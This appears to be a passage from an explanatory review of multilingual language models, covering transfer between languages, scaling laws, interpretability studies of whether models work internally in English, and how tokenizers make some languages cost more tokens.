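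This doesn't contradict the Fake-English result, because the experiments measured different things. A way of comparing sentences applies to millions of examples, so the model has many chances to learn to do it the same way across languages, whereas an invented fact about a bicycle company appears in only a handful of passages. The English–Arabic model also predicted text slightly better than a model trained on only one of its two languages, so something other than the facts did transfer between them.

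The strongest current models may share more between languages, since the score rose with model size and the models tested here were small. Their good exam results in Hindi don't show whether they do, because they have probably read many of the same facts in Hindi too.

### When other languages help and when they hurt

A model saves capacity by reusing structure across languages, but it must also learn each language's own vocabulary, grammar and spelling. If the model is too small for all of this, adding a language makes it worse at the others. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality, and Shani and colleagues list it among the main causes of performance gaps between languages.

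In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 small models in 252 languages to measure how adding text from other languages affects performance in a target language. They added text from ten other languages and estimated how much extra target-language text would have had the same effect. When the target language had only one million tokens, adding 100 million tokens from similar languages helped as much as 33% more target-language text, or about 330,000 tokens. Adding the same amount from dissimilar languages helped as much as 22% more.

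For languages that already had a billion tokens of text, however, adding another billion from other languages did as much harm as removing 63% of the target-language text. In the smallest models, which had less capacity, it did as much harm as removing 88%. In low-resource languages, similar grammar accounted for most of what the team could explain about the gains, and shared vocabulary explained little more.

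The largest of these models had 45 million parameters, far fewer than current large models, so the losses probably overstate what happens in a large model. But harm also appears in bigger models. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained billion-parameter models on French, German, Arabic or Chinese, with and without an equal amount of English. After about 11 billion tokens in the target language, English helped with French, made little difference to German, and slightly hurt Arabic and Chinese. The benefit shrank as the models read more of the target language.

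The poor results for Arabic and Chinese don't seem to be caused by the tokenizer alone. Many tokenizers split non-Latin scripts into small pieces, so von Rad and colleagues repeated the experiment with four tokenizers that gave these languages very different shares of the vocabulary. The languages ranked in the same order each time. Something about a different script or a more distant language limits transfer even when the tokenizer gives that language an adequate share of the vocabulary.

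### A formula for transfer

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, tried to predict these effects with a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its size and the amount of text it reads. They fitted it to the results of 774 training runs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. The error in a target language is

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the effective amount of text. *E* is the error that would remain however large both became, and *A*, *B*, α and β are constants fitted to the data. What's new is how the formula counts the text:

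*D* = target text + τ₁ × text in language 1 + τ₂ × text in language 2 + τ₃ × text in language 3 + τ₀ × all other text

Each τ measures how much a token in another language helps, relative to a token in the target language. If τ₁ were 0.1, ten tokens of language 1 would help as much as one token of the target language.

The formula also discounts repetition, which matters for languages with little text. If a language has *U* different tokens of text and the model reads *R* tokens by going over them repeatedly, they count as

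*U* × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(*R*/*U* − 1))) / λ]

where λ sets how fast repetition loses its value. However often the model rereads the text, this can never exceed *U* × (1 + 1/λ), so repetition cannot make up for a severe shortage.

It matters a good deal which languages a model learns together. Longpre and colleagues tested the formula on mixtures of languages that they had not used to fit it. The formula explained 64% of the variation in error when it included only the target language, 66% when it also included all other languages as a single block, and 82% when three of those languages had their own weights.

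They also built a table of how 38 languages affect one another. For each pair, they compared a model trained on the target language alone with one trained half on the target and half on another language. If the first model reaches some level of error after *d* tokens and the second needs *s* tokens to match it, the transfer score is

(2*d* − *s*) / *d*

A score of zero means the second model needed as much target-language text as the first, so the other language made no difference. A positive score means it helped, and a negative score means it interfered. Here *d* was 42 billion tokens. The team measured only 80 of the 1,444 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results, so individual scores are somewhat uncertain.

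English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main version of the table, more than any other language. French came next with 16. The average score was −0.23 for languages with the same script and −0.39 for languages with different scripts, so most pairings did some harm at this amount of text. Help often went only one way. French and Spanish helped each other about equally, but across all pairs, how much one language helped another barely predicted how much it was helped in return. English gained less from other languages than they gained from it.

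A further formula covers the cost of adding languages when each gets an equal share of the text. To serve four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language then needs 32% less text than before, which is the benefit of transfer. But the computing cost grows with model size times text, so it rises by a factor of

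1.4 × 2.74 ≈ 3.8

Training four separate models would take four times as much computing as training one, so sharing saves only about 4% of the computing. The larger benefit is that each language needs less text, and most languages don't have enough.

### Following instructions in other languages

Post-training raises the same question about behaviour. If people teach a model in English how to act, does it act that way in French? An early, influential observation came from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that a language detector classed about 96% of the model's roughly 110,000 post-training examples as English. They thought the true figure might be 99% or more. That leaves perhaps 1,000 to 4,000 examples in at least 20 other languages.

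InstructGPT nevertheless followed some instructions in those languages. One French prompt asked for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with more story prompts, as if continuing a list, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. Ouyang and colleagues chose the prompts to illustrate the point but did not select among the outputs. They noticed that InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language.

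"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" gives examples of InstructGPT following instructions in other languages, but does not measure how often it succeeds. The paper treats these examples as some evidence that a model can learn to follow instructions in general, including where people have given it little direct training. This would be very useful, because people can't supervise a model on every task in every language. The paper calls for more research on whether such generalisation grows as models become more capable.

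The French example is weak evidence about how English training affects languages that the model has seen little of. French was the largest language after English in GPT-3's pretraining text, and GPT-3 could already follow such instructions when prompted more carefully, so post-training probably made the model use an ability it already had. English-heavy post-training also made the model worse at translating from French to English, and mixing pretraining text back in only partly fixed this.

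The Fake-English experiments give a better idea of how far English training carries over, because they include scores. After learning a task only in English, the ordinary models scored 72% in Spanish but 60% in Hindi. Later results for chatbots are similarly uneven. Many of the Zulu responses in HealMed were in the wrong language or switched between languages, so the fault that OpenAI saw in 2022 persists. Developers also don't rely on generalisation alone. Meta safety-tuned Llama 3 for several languages besides English, although refusals, like other trained behaviour, can partly carry over to languages left out of post-training.

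## What happens inside a model when it answers in another language?

When a model answers a question in Chinese, its early layers turn the Chinese tokens into a representation of their meaning. Its middle layers work on that meaning in a form largely the same for every language, and its last layers turn the result into Chinese words. Most researchers accept this outline, but they disagree about whether the middle layers work in English, in concepts that belong to no language, or, in larger models, in a separate form for each language. The dispute is about the model's activations, not the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer.

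### Following one word through the layers

A prompt might list four French words with their Chinese translations, then give *fleur* ("flower") and stop just after the opening quotation mark for the fifth translation. The model should continue with 花. It predicts the next token from the activations at the quotation mark, so those activations, which at first represent only the punctuation mark, must yield 花 by the last layer.

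The logit lens, a technique from a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, gives a view of what happens in between. Normally, a model converts activations into probabilities only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion after an earlier layer *j*:

*P*ⱼ(*t*) = exp(*u*ₜ · *h*ⱼ) / Σᵥ exp(*u*ᵥ · *h*ⱼ)

Here *h*ⱼ is the list of activations after layer *j*, rescaled to a standard size, and *u*ₜ is a list of the same length that the model stores for token *t*. The dot multiplies matching numbers and adds the results, and the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. A token gets a high probability if its stored list points in a similar direction to the activations. If the score *u*ₜ · *h*ⱼ is 2 higher for "flower" than for 花, the lens makes "flower" e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable.

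*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used the lens on the three sizes of Llama 2, whose training text was about 90% English. The models had to translate a word, repeat a word, or fill a gap in a sentence such as "A ___ is used to play sports like soccer and basketball". The team chose 139 words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so they could read the probability of each version directly. They also ran the tests in German, French and Russian.

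When the models translated words or filled gaps, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Then the English word rose sharply, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word overtook it only near the end. The largest model, which has 80 layers, went through these phases when translating into Chinese:

| Layers | Uncertainty about the next token | Leading language | Token energy |
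|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | none | about 20% |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English | about 20% |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese | rises to 30% |

Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, so an even guess among them would have an uncertainty of about 15 bits. The uncertainty in the first 40 layers is close to that, which means the lens shows almost nothing there. An uncertainty of 1 to 2 bits is like choosing among two to four equally likely tokens.

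### Why "flower" does not have to mean English

Wendler and colleagues doubt that Llama 2 translates *fleur* into English and then into Chinese, because the token energy in the middle layers, shown in the last column of the table, is only 20%. Token energy measures how closely the activations line up with the stored lists for tokens, compared with how closely those lists line up with one another. At 20%, most of what the middle layers represent has no direct effect on the choice of the next word. This part may include the context and the fact that the answer should be in Chinese, which later layers need.

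They propose that the middle layers represent the concept of a flower. This representation lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one because the model learned the concept mostly from English text. The logit lens can only output tokens, so it gives the nearest one, "flower". In their words, the model works in "concepts that are biased toward English".

The tokenizer may also contribute to the English phase. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of that word rose at the same time as the probability of its English translation, while in the other languages the English probability rose first. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian words. The English phase seems to be shorter when the model has a single token for the word.

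The logit lens cannot establish what the middle layers represent, because it misses anything that does not correspond to a token. It also cannot show that the model uses the English word, only that the activations are close to it. To test whether the model uses the word, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answer changes.

### The case for English

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that the middle layers are centred on English. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word had appeared in the logit lens beforehand. For nouns and verbs, it often had. When Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat on a lake, "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in English first, but the grammatical words *du* and *le* did not.

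In Mandarin, the share of words that did so was 71% for Gemma 2, 69% for Mixtral, 55% for Llama 3.1 and 41% for Aya 23, which its developers trained on 23 languages. Mandarin gives the cleanest comparison because none of its words are spelled like English words. In Dutch, for example, *water* in the middle layers could be either Dutch or English.

Schut and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a list of numbers to the activations to push the model towards a topic. To make a model write about love, for example, they could use the vector

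*v* = *h*(love) − *h*(hate)

and add a multiple of it to the activations in some layer. The sentences the model wrote were in Dutch, French, German or Mandarin, yet vectors computed from English text generally worked better than vectors computed from the language of the sentence. Schut and colleagues reason that in a truly universal space, vectors from every language would work about equally well.

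This is good evidence that English has a special role, but weaker evidence that the models work in English. An English vector might work better simply because the model has read far more English and represents the topic more precisely in it. Another of their experiments also fits the view that meaning and language are separate. They suggest that the activations for the capital of Canada may split into two parts:

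*h*(question in Dutch) = *h*(Ottawa) + *h*(Dutch)

*h*(question in English) = *h*(Ottawa) + *h*(English)

If the activations in both languages contain *h*(Ottawa), a blend of the two should still contain all of it. When researchers blended activations this way, the model's accuracy stayed between its accuracies in the two languages, and only the language of the answer changed, though the models tended to answer in English.

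*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reviews other work that points the same way. The experiments used activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. According to the paper, researchers could change the language and the concept independently, and the model determined the language in earlier layers than the concept.

### Shared grammar

Activations are hard to interpret because each number in them takes part in representing many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites them as a sum of a few more meaningful parts, called features:

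*x* = *b* + *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + error

Each *v* is the fixed direction for one feature, and each *f* is how strongly that feature is active. At any moment, *f* is zero for most features. One feature might be active on plural nouns and another on the past tense.

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the middle layer of the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Aya 23, and tested them in 23 languages. They trained simple classifiers to detect grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense from the activations, then found the 32 autoencoder features that mattered most to each classifier. Languages shared up to half of these features for the same property. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

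Removing the features that at least two languages shared cut the classifiers' average accuracy on Llama 3 to 61%, close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them cut it to 64%, so this small set accounted for most of the drop. Languages shared features about as extensively in Llama 3, which learned mainly from English, as in Aya.

Brinkmann and colleagues then changed a single feature while a model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often turned a present-tense translation into a past-tense one, or a singular into a plural, and it rarely disturbed other grammatical properties. But they often had to set the feature far above its natural range, which sometimes produced nonsense. Some features that mattered to the classifiers also had little effect on what the model wrote, which suggests that a model can represent a property without using it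 at the output.

The autoencoders learned from mostly English text, so they could have missed features that only other languages use. The team checked that the autoencoders also reconstructed activations from other languages well. A later study, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), instead finds an intervention that works in one language and tests it in others. It covers subject-verb agreement, pronoun gender, and sentences in which the object has moved to the front, and concludes that models reuse grammatical abstractions across languages.

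### The neurons that move text into the shared space

If languages share a space in the middle layers, something must bring each one into it and out again. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) looked for neurons that do this in Llama 3 and two other models of similar size. A neuron here is a single unit within a layer that, when active, adds its own fixed list of numbers to the activations. Tezuka and Inoue scored each neuron by how far it moved a sentence's activations towards the centre of the shared space or, in later layers, towards the centre of a particular language.

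The model's internal representations of sentences in English, Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean started apart, moved closer together in the middle layers and separated again at the end. Those for Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout, while those for Japanese and Korean never fully merged with the others.

In a model's middle layers, activations are normally more similar for a sentence and its translation than for two unrelated sentences. This difference shrank sharply when Tezuka and Inoue switched off the 1,000 neurons (0.2% of the total) that contributed most to bringing a language into the shared space. They then tested Llama 3 on factual questions, scoring each answer by the words it shared with the correct one. The table covers questions on which the model originally scored above 0.5.

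| Language | Original score | Change with transfer neurons off | Change with 1,000 random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.64 | −0.49 | −0.04 |
| Dutch | 0.64 | −0.41 | −0.03 |
| Japanese | 0.66 | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| Korean | 0.64 | −0.06 | −0.01 |

The neurons clearly matter, since random neurons from the same layers made almost no difference. But Japanese and Korean lost least, which is odd because they start furthest from English and might be expected to depend most on being moved. Perhaps the model answers questions in these languages partly without the shared space, which would fit their incomplete convergence.

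Tezuka and Inoue assumed that the shared space was English, so their study cannot show whether it is. They defined the space's centre as the average of the English activations and those of the other language.

### Opposites in three languages

In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used circuit tracing, a method that tracks how features affect one another from layer to layer. The same core features for smallness and for opposites were active in each language. Together they activated features for largeness, which later features turned into "large", *grand* or 大.

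The researchers could change each part separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of the original prompt. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" produced the opposite of "hot", again in the original prompt's language. Replacing the features that track the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. As in Brinkmann and colleagues' experiments, some of these changes needed unnaturally strong activations.

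English still had an advantage, because the shared features for largeness were connected more directly to English output words, while French and Chinese outputs depended more on additional features for producing words in those languages. So English seems to be the model's default output language, even though the model's main steps are not tied to English.

The method's main weakness is that, according to Anthropic, it captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Anthropic also says that some of what the method finds may be an artefact of the tools. The task tested was also about as easy as a multilingual task can be, since it only required finding the opposite of a common adjective in three well-resourced languages.

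### Do larger models share more or less?

To see whether languages share features beyond such examples, Anthropic's researchers recorded which features were active when a model read paragraphs and their translations. They divided the number of features active in both languages by the number active in either. This proportion was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, and the difference was especially clear for languages with different scripts, such as English and Chinese.

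Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, found what looks like the opposite. They gave multiple-choice questions to three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. At each layer they used the logit lens to compare the probability of the answers in the language of the question with that of the same answers in English:

log [*p*(answers in the question's language) / *p*(answers in English)]

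A value below zero means the activations are closer to English. In the smaller models, including Gemma with 2 and 9 billion parameters, the value fell below zero in the middle layers, consistent with Wendler and colleagues' results. In Gemma with 27 billion parameters, the activations were closer to the question's own language from layer 22 onwards. The activations in Qwen with 7 and 32 billion parameters also moved towards the question's language. In plots, the activations of the largest Gemma grouped more tightly by language than those of the 9-billion version.

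Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Anthropic counted shared features, and Lim and colleagues measured which language's words lay nearest. If activations split into a part for Ottawa and a part for Dutch, a larger model could have a stronger Dutch part. The lens would then favour Dutch words and the sentences would group by language, even if the Ottawa part were exactly the same as in English. Applying both measures to the same models would show whether this explanation is right. Anthropic also compared only two models, in three languages with plenty of text, whereas one of Lim and colleagues' tests covers 122 languages.

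Lim and colleagues go further and argue that working in separate language spaces makes models less accurate and less consistent. In many of their tests, models were least accurate in the languages furthest from English by their measure, and answers in those languages agreed least with answers in other languages. But low-resource languages may be both further from English and worse learned, so the correlation does not show that distance causes either problem. On the test with 122 languages, the correlation between distance and consistency also weakened with model size, from −0.4 for the smallest Qwen model to zero for the largest, although on a test with only ten languages it stayed at −0.9 for all three Qwen models.

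To test the cause more directly, the researchers computed the average difference between a model's activations on English questions and on the same questions in another language, then added it to the activations during new questions. Pushing the smallest Gemma's activations towards English made it more accurate, and pushing them away made it less accurate. The method helped larger models less, and in the largest Qwen it sometimes made answers more consistent with the English ones but less accurate. A shared space near English seems to help small models, while larger ones can apparently retrieve what they learned in another language without it.

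### Does the shared space need English?

The most direct test is to train a model without English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained 12-layer models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up anything from 20% to 90% of the text. They trained another model on equal amounts of the other four languages and no English at all. For each feature they calculated

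*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is the share of the feature's activity that comes from each language. *H* is zero for a feature that is active in only one language and highest for one that is equally active in all of them.

In every 12-layer model, including the one trained without English, *H* was low in the early layers, highest in the middle and lower again at the end. A shared space therefore does not depend on English. English did affect that space, since the overlap between other languages' features and English ones rose from 77% to 84% as the English share of the training text grew.

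These models had only about 178 million parameters, and the pattern did not appear in even smaller ones with four layers. A larger experiment also suggests that models can develop a shared space without translations. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) describes four models with 1.4 billion parameters each. Passages paired with their translations made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of their training text. Sharing was strongest in the middle layers of all four models, and the paired text at most made it develop sooner.

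The words nearest to a model's middle-layer representations are not always English. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) reports that when a model was given English recordings and English prompts, the top word in its middle layers was English 52.6% of the time and Chinese 38.5%. The Chinese word for music came first on 30% of music clips but only 6% of other clips, so the Chinese words did not just reflect a general tendency to produce common Chinese tokens.

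All this is evidence against the idea that models literally translate everything into English. There is also evidence against the idea that they use a neutral space that is the same for every language. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained only on English with models trained on English and one of eight other languages. Adding the second language changed how 1,000 English concepts were arranged relative to one another. In all 32 comparisons, these changes were larger than the differences between English-only models that started from different random numbers. The study made these comparisons after lining up the models' representations as closely as possible, so a good match between two languages can hide differences in how a model represents concepts.

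Which parts of a model are active for a language also depends on the script. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for units (neurons and features) that are active mainly for one language, then rewrote the same sentences in Latin letters. The units for a language such as Hindi in its usual script were mostly different from the units for the same language in Latin letters. The overlap between the two sets was typically below 0.3 across languages, on a scale where 1 means identical. The overlap with English was close to zero, so Latin letters did not make the models treat the text as English. Shuffling the words of a sentence changed the units much less than changing the script did. Models with 8 and 9 billion parameters also used largely separate units for the two scripts, even though they understood the rewritten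 text better.

Verma and colleagues conclude that models do not merge languages into a single common one. However, they selected units that respond to particular languages, which leaves out the units most likely to carry shared meaning. A model could use separate units for Hindi in each script and still arrive at the same concept in both. The best-supported view at present is that models share much of their grammar and many concepts across languages, with a bias towards the languages most common in their training data, though much remains specific to each language and script.

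### When the right concept becomes the wrong word

A model can find the right answer in its middle layers and still fail to express it. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens when models translate single words. They had Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, each with 8 billion parameters, translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages, a total of 108 language pairs. They used the logit lens to check whether the right word had appeared in an earlier layer in any language except the source.

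For about 92% of correct answers, the right word had appeared in an earlier layer in a language other than the target. In Llama 3.1, 48.5% of these correct intermediate words were English, compared with 30.7% in the more multilingual Aya. The rest were mostly in other high-resource languages. The models switched to the target language in roughly the last four layers. They usually turned the correct concept into the correct French word, but when the target was Marathi, they moved away from the correct words in other languages and often failed to produce the Marathi one.

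The team calculated the share of failures that arose at this last step:

(words correct in the middle − words correct at the end) / words wrong at the end

For 78% of the language combinations in Llama 3.1 and 65% in Aya, more than half of the translation failures arose at the output, meaning the model had the right concept but didn't give the right translation. The share was especially high when the target was a low-resource language. For example, if a model has the right concept for 280 of 400 words but translates only 100 correctly, 180 of its 300 failures, or 60%, arose at the output.

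The figure may be somewhat too high. Bafna and colleagues counted the middle layers as correct if any of several layers gave the right word in any of dozens of languages, but the final answer had to match a list of translations in one language. The lists came from Google Translate, and if they left out more synonyms in Marathi than in French, some correct Marathi answers would have been counted as failures.

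Models can also fail to understand the input. Aya got few Telugu words right, even in its middle layers and even when the target language was French, so it had apparently not understood them. The same problem probably explains why articles in Fon barely helped the models in da Silva and Eicher's test, where all the answers were in English.

Harrasse and colleagues looked for weak points by training their model further on Arabic, Chinese or German and checking which features changed. The largest changes were in the last layers, where features became better at producing words of the target language. This fits Bafna and colleagues' results, but Harrasse and colleagues also found a problem in the early layers. The tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, even though it had been trained on equal amounts of text in each language. The first few of the model's 12 layers put these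 words back together, which left fewer layers for working out what they meant.

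## Why does the same text take more tokens in some languages?

Tokenizers split the same text into more pieces in some languages than in others for two reasons. Some scripts take more bytes to store, and developers build tokenizers mostly from English text, so English gets more of the long tokens. Companies charge by the token and models write one token at a time, so the same request can cost more and take longer in Hindi or Khmer than in English.

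### From letters to bytes

Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. Nearly all web pages use an encoding called UTF-8, which needs one byte for an English letter, two for an Arabic letter, and three for a character in Chinese, Khmer or Devanagari, the script of Hindi. UTF-8 has room for only 128 one-byte characters, and English letters, digits and punctuation take up most of them.

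The word "hello" takes 5 bytes. The Hindi greeting नमस्ते (*namaste*) takes 18 because it has six characters of three bytes each: four consonants, a vowel sign, and a mark that joins two of the consonants.

| Character | न | म | स | ् | त | े |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 224 164 168 | 224 164 174 | 224 164 184 | 224 165 141 | 224 164 164 | 224 165 135 |

Researchers measure this difference with the byte premium:

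byte premium = bytes in the other language / bytes in English, for the same content

For the two greetings, the premium is 18/5 = 3.6, although one word is too little text for a reliable figure. The premium depends on both the script and how many characters a language needs to express the same meaning. A Chinese character takes three bytes but often replaces several English letters. Most French letters take one byte, but Serval (2026) found in *The Invisible Language Tax* that French translations of English news had 18% more characters than the originals.

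### Merging bytes into tokens

A model could read bytes directly, but the sequences would be very long. Most developers shorten them with byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly joins the most common pair of neighbouring pieces into a new token. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, illustrate it with the text "she_shakes_shoes", where underscores stand for spaces:

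| Merge | Text after the merge | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| none | s h e _ s h a k e s _ s h o e s | 16 |
| s + h | sh e _ sh a k e s _ sh o e s | 13 |
| _ + sh | sh e _sh a k e s _sh o e s | 11 |
| e + s | sh e _sh a k es _sh o es | 9 |

No pair now occurs more than once, so the merging stops. With a real training corpus, merging stops when the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose, such as 200,000 tokens. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order, so "shoe" becomes sh, o and e.

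Most tokenizers start from the 256 possible bytes, which lets them handle any script. Because the pairs in "hello" occur in many English words, a tokenizer trained mostly on English text might soon learn the four merges that turn the word into a single token: h + e, l + l, he + ll and hell + o.

The pairs in नमस्ते are much rarer in that text. All six characters begin with the bytes 224 164 or 224 165, so the tokenizer would probably learn those two pairs first. That would reduce the word from 18 tokens to 12, which is still two per character. Six more merges would give each character its own token, and joining characters into syllables or words would take further merges. If English pairs fill the vocabulary first, the word stays split into 6 or 12 tokens. A token such as 224 164 also gives the model little information, because 64 different characters begin with it.

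Training a tokenizer on equal amounts of text from each language does not fully remove the difference in token counts. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) trained tokenizers on translations of the same text, with one language per script and vocabularies of 5,000 to 50,000 tokens. Some scripts still needed more tokens than others, even with the largest vocabularies.

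### How large the differences are

The token premium compares token counts instead of bytes:

token premium = tokens in the other language / tokens in English, for the same content and tokenizer

The two premiums are related:

token premium = byte premium × (bytes per token in English / bytes per token in the other language)

A language with a byte premium of 3 would need no more tokens than English if each of its tokens held three times as many bytes as an English token.

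In 2023, Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues found in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* that one translation of a text could take up to 15 times as many tokens as another. Ahia and colleagues found that ChatGPT's tokenizer at the time used up to five times as many tokens for languages with their own scripts, such as Telugu and Georgian, as for languages in Latin script.

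Newer tokenizers have narrowed the gap, though not for every language. In September 2026, Serval published token premiums for widely used models, based on professional translations of English news. In the table, OpenAI's tokenizer is the one its GPT-5 models use, and DeepSeek's is the one V3 and V4 share.

| Language | OpenAI | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3 | DeepSeek | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
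| Chinese | 1.26 | 1.09 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.58 | 1.31 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.52 | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.73 | 1.30 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 4.56 | 2.90 | 2.63 | 1.84 |
| Tahitian | 2.08 | 2.22 | 2.34 | 2.36 | 2.35 | 2.27 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 6.27 | 6.46 | 8.50 | 14.32 |

Across 124 translations, the median language's premium ranged from 1.69 to 2.15, depending on the tokenizer. Chinese needed fewer tokens than French with every tokenizer in the table except Mistral's, even though each Chinese character takes three bytes. Tahitian uses the Latin alphabet but needed more than twice as many tokens as English.

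Serval also measured the tokenizer of Anthropic's Claude 5 models, which had a premium of 1.45 for French and 1.15 for Chinese. But it split the English text into about 84,000 tokens, compared with 52,000 to 54,000 for the other tokenizers. A low premium doesn't mean a low price, so comparing two companies' prices requires counting the tokens each would charge for the same document.

Published premiums can also be misleading. Churchill and Skiena report that Google's T5 needs only 0.29 times as many tokens for Chinese as for English. But T5's vocabulary contains just ten three-byte characters, so its placeholder for unknown text probably replaced long stretches of Chinese. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) excludes such cases.

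Some studies compare tokens per word, which gives different results because a word carries more meaning in some languages than in others. With OpenAI's tokenizer, *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports a premium of 2.26 for Zulu, which has long words, and 1.35 for Hausa. Câmara counted all the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found a higher premium for Hausa (2.15) than for Zulu (1.62). Câmara's figure for Vietnamese, 3.56, is also far above Churchill and Skiena's 1.50 for the same tokenizer. The Vietnamese figures may differ because Unicode, the standard list of characters, allows an accented letter to be either one character or a letter followed by separate marks, which can take extra tokens.

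### What the extra tokens cost

Suppose a company has a model summarise 1,000 documents. In English, each document takes 10,000 tokens and each summary 1,000. At $2.50 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, the prices Somide uses for GPT-5, the cost is

10 × $2.50 + 1 × $10 = $35

The table shows what happens in other languages with OpenAI's tokenizer. It uses Serval's premiums and assumes that the model writes 100 tokens per second. The last two rows measure content by the number of tokens it would take in English.

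| | English | French | Hindi | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token premium | 1.00 | 1.36 | 1.61 | 3.24 |
| Cost of 1,000 summaries | $35.00 | $47.60 | $56.35 | $113.40 |
| Time to write one summary | 10 s | 13.6 s | 16.1 s | 32.4 s |
| Content that fits in a 128,000-token context window | 128,000 | 94,100 | 79,500 | 39,500 |
| Content in a billion training tokens | 1,000 million | 735 million | 621 million | 309 million |

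The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. In 2023, ChatGPT's held only 4,096 tokens. Ahia and colleagues found that worked examples improved results in most languages, but most of their summarisation tests in Telugu and Amharic left no room for even one. Larger windows have made this rarer, but a Khmer document still takes up three times as much of the window as the same document in English.

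The premium reduces the content used in training only if the developer sets a fixed number of tokens for each language. With a low-resource language, a developer might use all the available text, so the premium would require more computation without reducing the content. Datasets measured in bytes have a similar problem, because a gigabyte of text contains less content in a language with a high byte premium. Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, found that correcting for this narrowed the gap between languages with different types of morphology more than anything else they tested.

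The difference in price can grow in long conversations, because many applications resend the whole conversation at every turn and some companies charge more for long prompts. Google charges $2 per million tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts of up to 200,000 tokens and $4 for longer ones. Serval simulated a conversation that grows by 5,000 tokens per turn in English and 1.41 times as many in French. The French version reaches the higher price at turn 29, 12 turns before the English version. During those 12 turns, French costs 2 × 1.41 ≈ 2.8 times as much as English. The simulation leaves out the discount many companies offer for storing the earlier conversation, which would reduce these costs.

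Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, estimate that doubling the number of tokens quadruples the cost of training. This is probably too high. Only the computation for attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with one another, grows with the square of the text's length, and developers usually cut training text into pieces of a fixed length, so twice as many tokens cost about twice as much.

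### Do more tokens make a model less accurate?

Lundin and colleagues tested ten models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages and five subjects. In all 50 combinations of model and subject, accuracy was lower in languages with more tokens per word. The link was statistically significant in 12 combinations after correction for the number of tests, and in those, accuracy was 8 to 18.5 percentage points lower for each extra token per word. However, the 50 results are far from independent because they all come from the same few languages. The team also notes that languages with more tokens per word tend to have less training text, which could explain the lower accuracy.

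Somide found no such link for GPT-4o in 15 African languages (a correlation of 0.04). Amharic had by far the highest premium, 7.36 per word, but the model answered 59% of the questions correctly. In Wolof, which had a premium of only 1.52, it answered 37% correctly. Wolof uses the Latin alphabet, which keeps its token count low, but has very little text for a model to learn from. Lundin and colleagues' results for GPT-4o don't contradict this, since none remained significant after correction. With so few languages, neither study can rule out a moderate effect.

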